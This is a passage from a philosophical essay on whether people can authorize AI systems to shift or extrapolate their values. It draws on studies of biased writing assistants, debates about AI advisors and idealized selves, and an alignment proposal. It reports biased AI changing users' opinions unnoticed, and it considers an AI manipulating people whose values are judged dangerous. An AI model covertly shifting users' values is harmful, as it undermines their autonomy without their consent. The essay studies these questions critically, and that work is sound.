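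Much of their evidence comes from short experiments. Vicente and Matute had participants classify medical images with help from a biased AI. Participants made more errors of the kind the AI made, and kept making them after they stopped using it. Jakesch and colleagues had people write posts about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. The posts tended to follow the assistant's view, and so did the opinions participants gave afterwards. Only 10 percent of participants noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30 percent when it didn't.

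These results show that an AI can influence people without their realizing it. But the condition is about whether they could have realized it, and they might have if someone had pointed out the bias. The experiments also tested single tasks and opinions about social media rather than people's central commitments. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that small shifts might accumulate over years of use, which is plausible, but the experiments are too short to test it.

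In a 2025 commentary, Aboodi argued that inauthentic shifts are a problem only when they result from manipulation, so they don't need their own category. He also argued that the worry about authenticity is peculiar to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) cultures. This second objection is a problem for Buijsman and colleagues, who had said that people from other cultures were especially at risk because language models tend to reflect American values. In their reply, *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) maintain that alienation from one's practical identity is a problem that designers of AI systems need to consider.

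Suppose software drafts the nurse's notes and, because of the records it learned from, describes each death partly in terms of the bed it frees. Nobody intended this or gains from it. After two years, she catches herself thinking of a dying man as a bed. On Aboodi's view, her complaint must be that someone manipulated her, but nobody did. Yet she has lost something she cared about, without any chance to object. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, makes a related point about social media. Standard accounts of manipulation require a manipulative intention or attitude. This is often missing when an algorithm chooses what people see, but the algorithm's influence can still be troubling.

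The disagreement is partly about words, since some philosophers count careless influence as manipulation. Aboodi's first objection also has some force, because colleagues could have taught the nurse the same habit, and we wouldn't usually say that they had violated her autonomy. The software differs mainly in scale, since it may be teaching the habit to every nurse in the country at once, leaving no colleague who would notice. As for culture, a village that prizes obedience to elders may care little whether each member's values are authentically her own, but it could still object if an American chatbot gradually taught its children to ignore the elders. Its complaint would be about losing a shared way of life, which supports the practical warning without relying on the ideal of authenticity.

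For someone who wants to authorize a process, whether she would find out about such a shift matters more than whether it counts as manipulation. The nurse's right to stop does little to protect her if she feels at every stage that nothing has happened.

### Deferring to an advisor

Defenders of delegation can point out that people rarely work out their lives alone, and often take advice they cannot check from priests, doctors and friends. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma that makes such help look necessary. Without AI, people may be overwhelmed by complicated decisions and lose their agency, but if they use it, they may lose their autonomy to whoever designs the choices they see.

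Queloz thinks that friendly conversation with an AI advisor would hide an imbalance of power, and argues in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) that preventing domination should come before helping people fulfil their aspirations. In a passage Lang quotes, an advisor tells its user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present view is an outlier. The advisor may be wrong, but she will find it hard to argue with. Lang (2026) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that she *should* find it hard. If 30 of her closest friends and relatives told her the same thing, or she read it in years of her own diaries, she ought to take it very seriously.

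The comparison works well for questions about what she has been like. It is weaker as a test of reliability, because 30 people who know her from different places will make different mistakes, while one program may have misread all 132 occasions in the same way. Friends and records also can't rule out that today's outlier is the start of a change she has good reason to make, since the nurse's first doubt about a rule of her church was an outlier too.

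Villiger identifies a further limit on what an advisor can know. Some bioethicists have proposed a personalized predictor that would estimate which treatment a patient wants, using data about similar people together with her own emails and posts. Villiger argues that when the choice is transformative, the prediction rests either on how other people valued the new outcome or on the patient's existing values, which don't yet include any about that outcome. The prediction can still be useful, since the customers of the Mystery Closet could rely on other people's reports, but calling it "personalized" can exaggerate how much of it comes from her. Villiger also considers letting people talk to a digital twin of themselves that has been through the change, and asks why that would help more than talking to a similar person who really has. The nurse has no such person to talk to, so for her a twin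 might be better than nothing.

People seem reluctant to hand over choices that they see as expressing who they are. The encyclopedia describes a study by Oktar and Lombrozo in which participants considered two possible romantic partners. One was the better match according to a method they were told to regard as accurate, and the other felt right. Participants strongly favoured the one who felt right. This suggests that many people wouldn't willingly let an AI settle such matters even if it was reliable, though it doesn't show that the method's choice would have been worse.

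Contentment is also not good evidence that delegation is going well. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes rules for AI systems that people treat as human, distinguishes false beliefs from a loss of authorship over one's decisions. A user who has gradually handed over her judgement may still be satisfied. If the nurse consulted an advisor every evening for ten years and then said she was happy to go on, it might be because the advice had been excellent or because she could no longer manage without it. Taking the advisor away for a month could help the operators tell which.

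Deferring to advisors is therefore reasonable in many cases, but most ordinary deference leaves the last step to the person. She hears the priest's advice and then decides whether to go to confession. Lang's advisor also leaves that step to the user. It tells her only what it thinks she would tell herself if she were more the person she wished she were, which is almost identical to a clause of CEV. But it then waits for her answer, whereas CEV would act on what it predicted. Lang adds that personalization can't coherently include submitting to an AI that disregards the user's own perspective, even if she asks for that.

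### Authority that the person grants

Carlsmith goes further and denies that an idealized self has any authority over a person until she gives it some. He had been attracted to the view that what is valuable for someone depends on what an idealized version of her would value. But that view needs a correct way to idealize her, and he can't find one. Full information leaves many conflicts between her values unsettled, her present opinions about how to idealize may be mistaken, and any improved self that could correct those opinions would need idealizing too.

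Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something he has no concept of. He would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass, but the enormous self tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. It may be seeing something precious that he can't see, or it may have become an alien that happens to have started out as him. Carlsmith doubts that there is any further fact for him to discover about which of these is true.

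Carlsmith thinks idealized selves can still be useful. He often imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and has endless patience, but is no cleverer than he is. He trusts it a great deal because he understands what it is. He then imagines that the ghost can copy itself, alter its own mind and build a civilization. He still wishes the ghosts well, but the stranger they become, the less he is inclined to defer to them. At some point, he can no longer simply discover whether their values are good by his own standards. He has to choose, and his choice partly makes him someone whose values include or exclude theirs. One of his friends was upset that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self, along with whatever in him would have produced it.

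One objection is that such choices are arbitrary. If nothing makes it right to listen to one self and wrong to listen to another, the nurse might as well choose at random. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out answer, though he thinks such choices differ from random ones because the person isn't indifferent between the options. Chang's account of commitment offers one way to develop this idea. It would also explain why someone with deep convictions can reasonably be more cautious than someone with few, since she has more to lose by deferring to a process that would replace those convictions.

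The view can also seem too convenient, because it lets people dismiss any self whose advice they dislike. But it doesn't excuse every mistake. Alfred is still wrong to take a robot for a puppy, and a self that tells him so gives him information he needs, whether or not he has given it any authority. A realist about value will object more strongly that if cruelty is bad whatever anyone chooses, a person who rejects a kinder version of herself is making a mistake. But on that view, she should heed the kinder self because it is right, not because it is an idealized version of her.

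If Carlsmith is right, the nurse can authorize a process whose result she can't assess, because authorizing it is up to her. She can also choose how much authority to give it. She might follow a self that had studied for ten years on most questions but not on how she prays. She might listen to one that had studied for three hundred years without agreeing to follow it, and not let it change how she prays either. On this account, it is hard to see how such a self could overrule her, since its authority comes from her continuing choice to defer to it. If she stops deferring, it can only advise her.

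### Leaving revision to people

Farbod Akhlaghi argues that when someone chooses a transformative experience to discover who she will become, she has a moral right that gives others a duty not to interfere with her "autonomous self-making". Suppose the nurse decides to enter a convent, and her sister is sure that she will be miserable. On this view, stopping her is harder to justify because the choice would transform her.

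The right can't be absolute, because it would then protect trying heroin for the first time as strongly as having a first child. Since it is a right to discover through one's own choices, its implications also depend on how AI is used. It would count against stopping the nurse if she chose to become an idealized self. But it would also count against an AI that moved her to an office on a model's recommendation, because she would learn who she became there without having chosen to find out. An AI that only told her its forecast wouldn't interfere in this way, though one that pressed the forecast on her every morning might.

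*On The Formal Definition of Alignment*, a post on an online forum, turns a similar idea into a proposal for how a superintelligent AI should behave. The AI would supply accurate facts and valid inferences, work out the best way to achieve what a person now values, and explain the plan to her. It would neither predict how her values will change nor try to change them. She could revise them whenever she liked, and could discuss them with the AI if she and the AI were about equally likely to change their minds. The AI could tell the nurse that an office job would leave her less time for her patients, but it wouldn't act now on a preference for office work that she might develop later.

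This avoids much of what is troubling about CEV, but separating facts from values is difficult in practice. An AI has to decide which facts to mention, and in what order. If it tells the nurse about pain relief first and religious comfort second, she may see her work differently, even though everything it says is true. Lang also accepts that there is rarely a neutral way to convey information.

Equal chances of changing one's mind don't guarantee equal influence either. Suppose two users hold views at 0 and 100 on a 100-point scale, and each talks to a separate copy of an AI whose view is at 50. In both conversations, each side moves 10 points towards the other. Each conversation is symmetrical, but the users are now at 10 and 90. If millions of people had such conversations every day, their values would converge around the AI's starting view. The post's goal is for values to remain diverse,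 so the rule would need to cover the combined effect of all the conversations as well as each one.

A critic who replied to the post thought its proposal amounted to CEV. The proposal treats as a separate topic the rare cases in which an AI might be justified in manipulating someone whose values are extremely dangerous. On the critic's reading, people would then be free to do what they want while their AI advisors looked ahead, and nobody could use that freedom to endanger anyone else's. This closely resembles CEV's volition, extrapolation and coherence. But looking ahead to prevent harm to others is importantly different from acting on what a person would want after centuries of reflection. How much freedom people kept would depend on who decided which values were dangerous. If the nurse came to think that nobody should perform the procedures she refuses, her colleagues might consider that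 a threat to patients, while she would consider it a matter of conscience.
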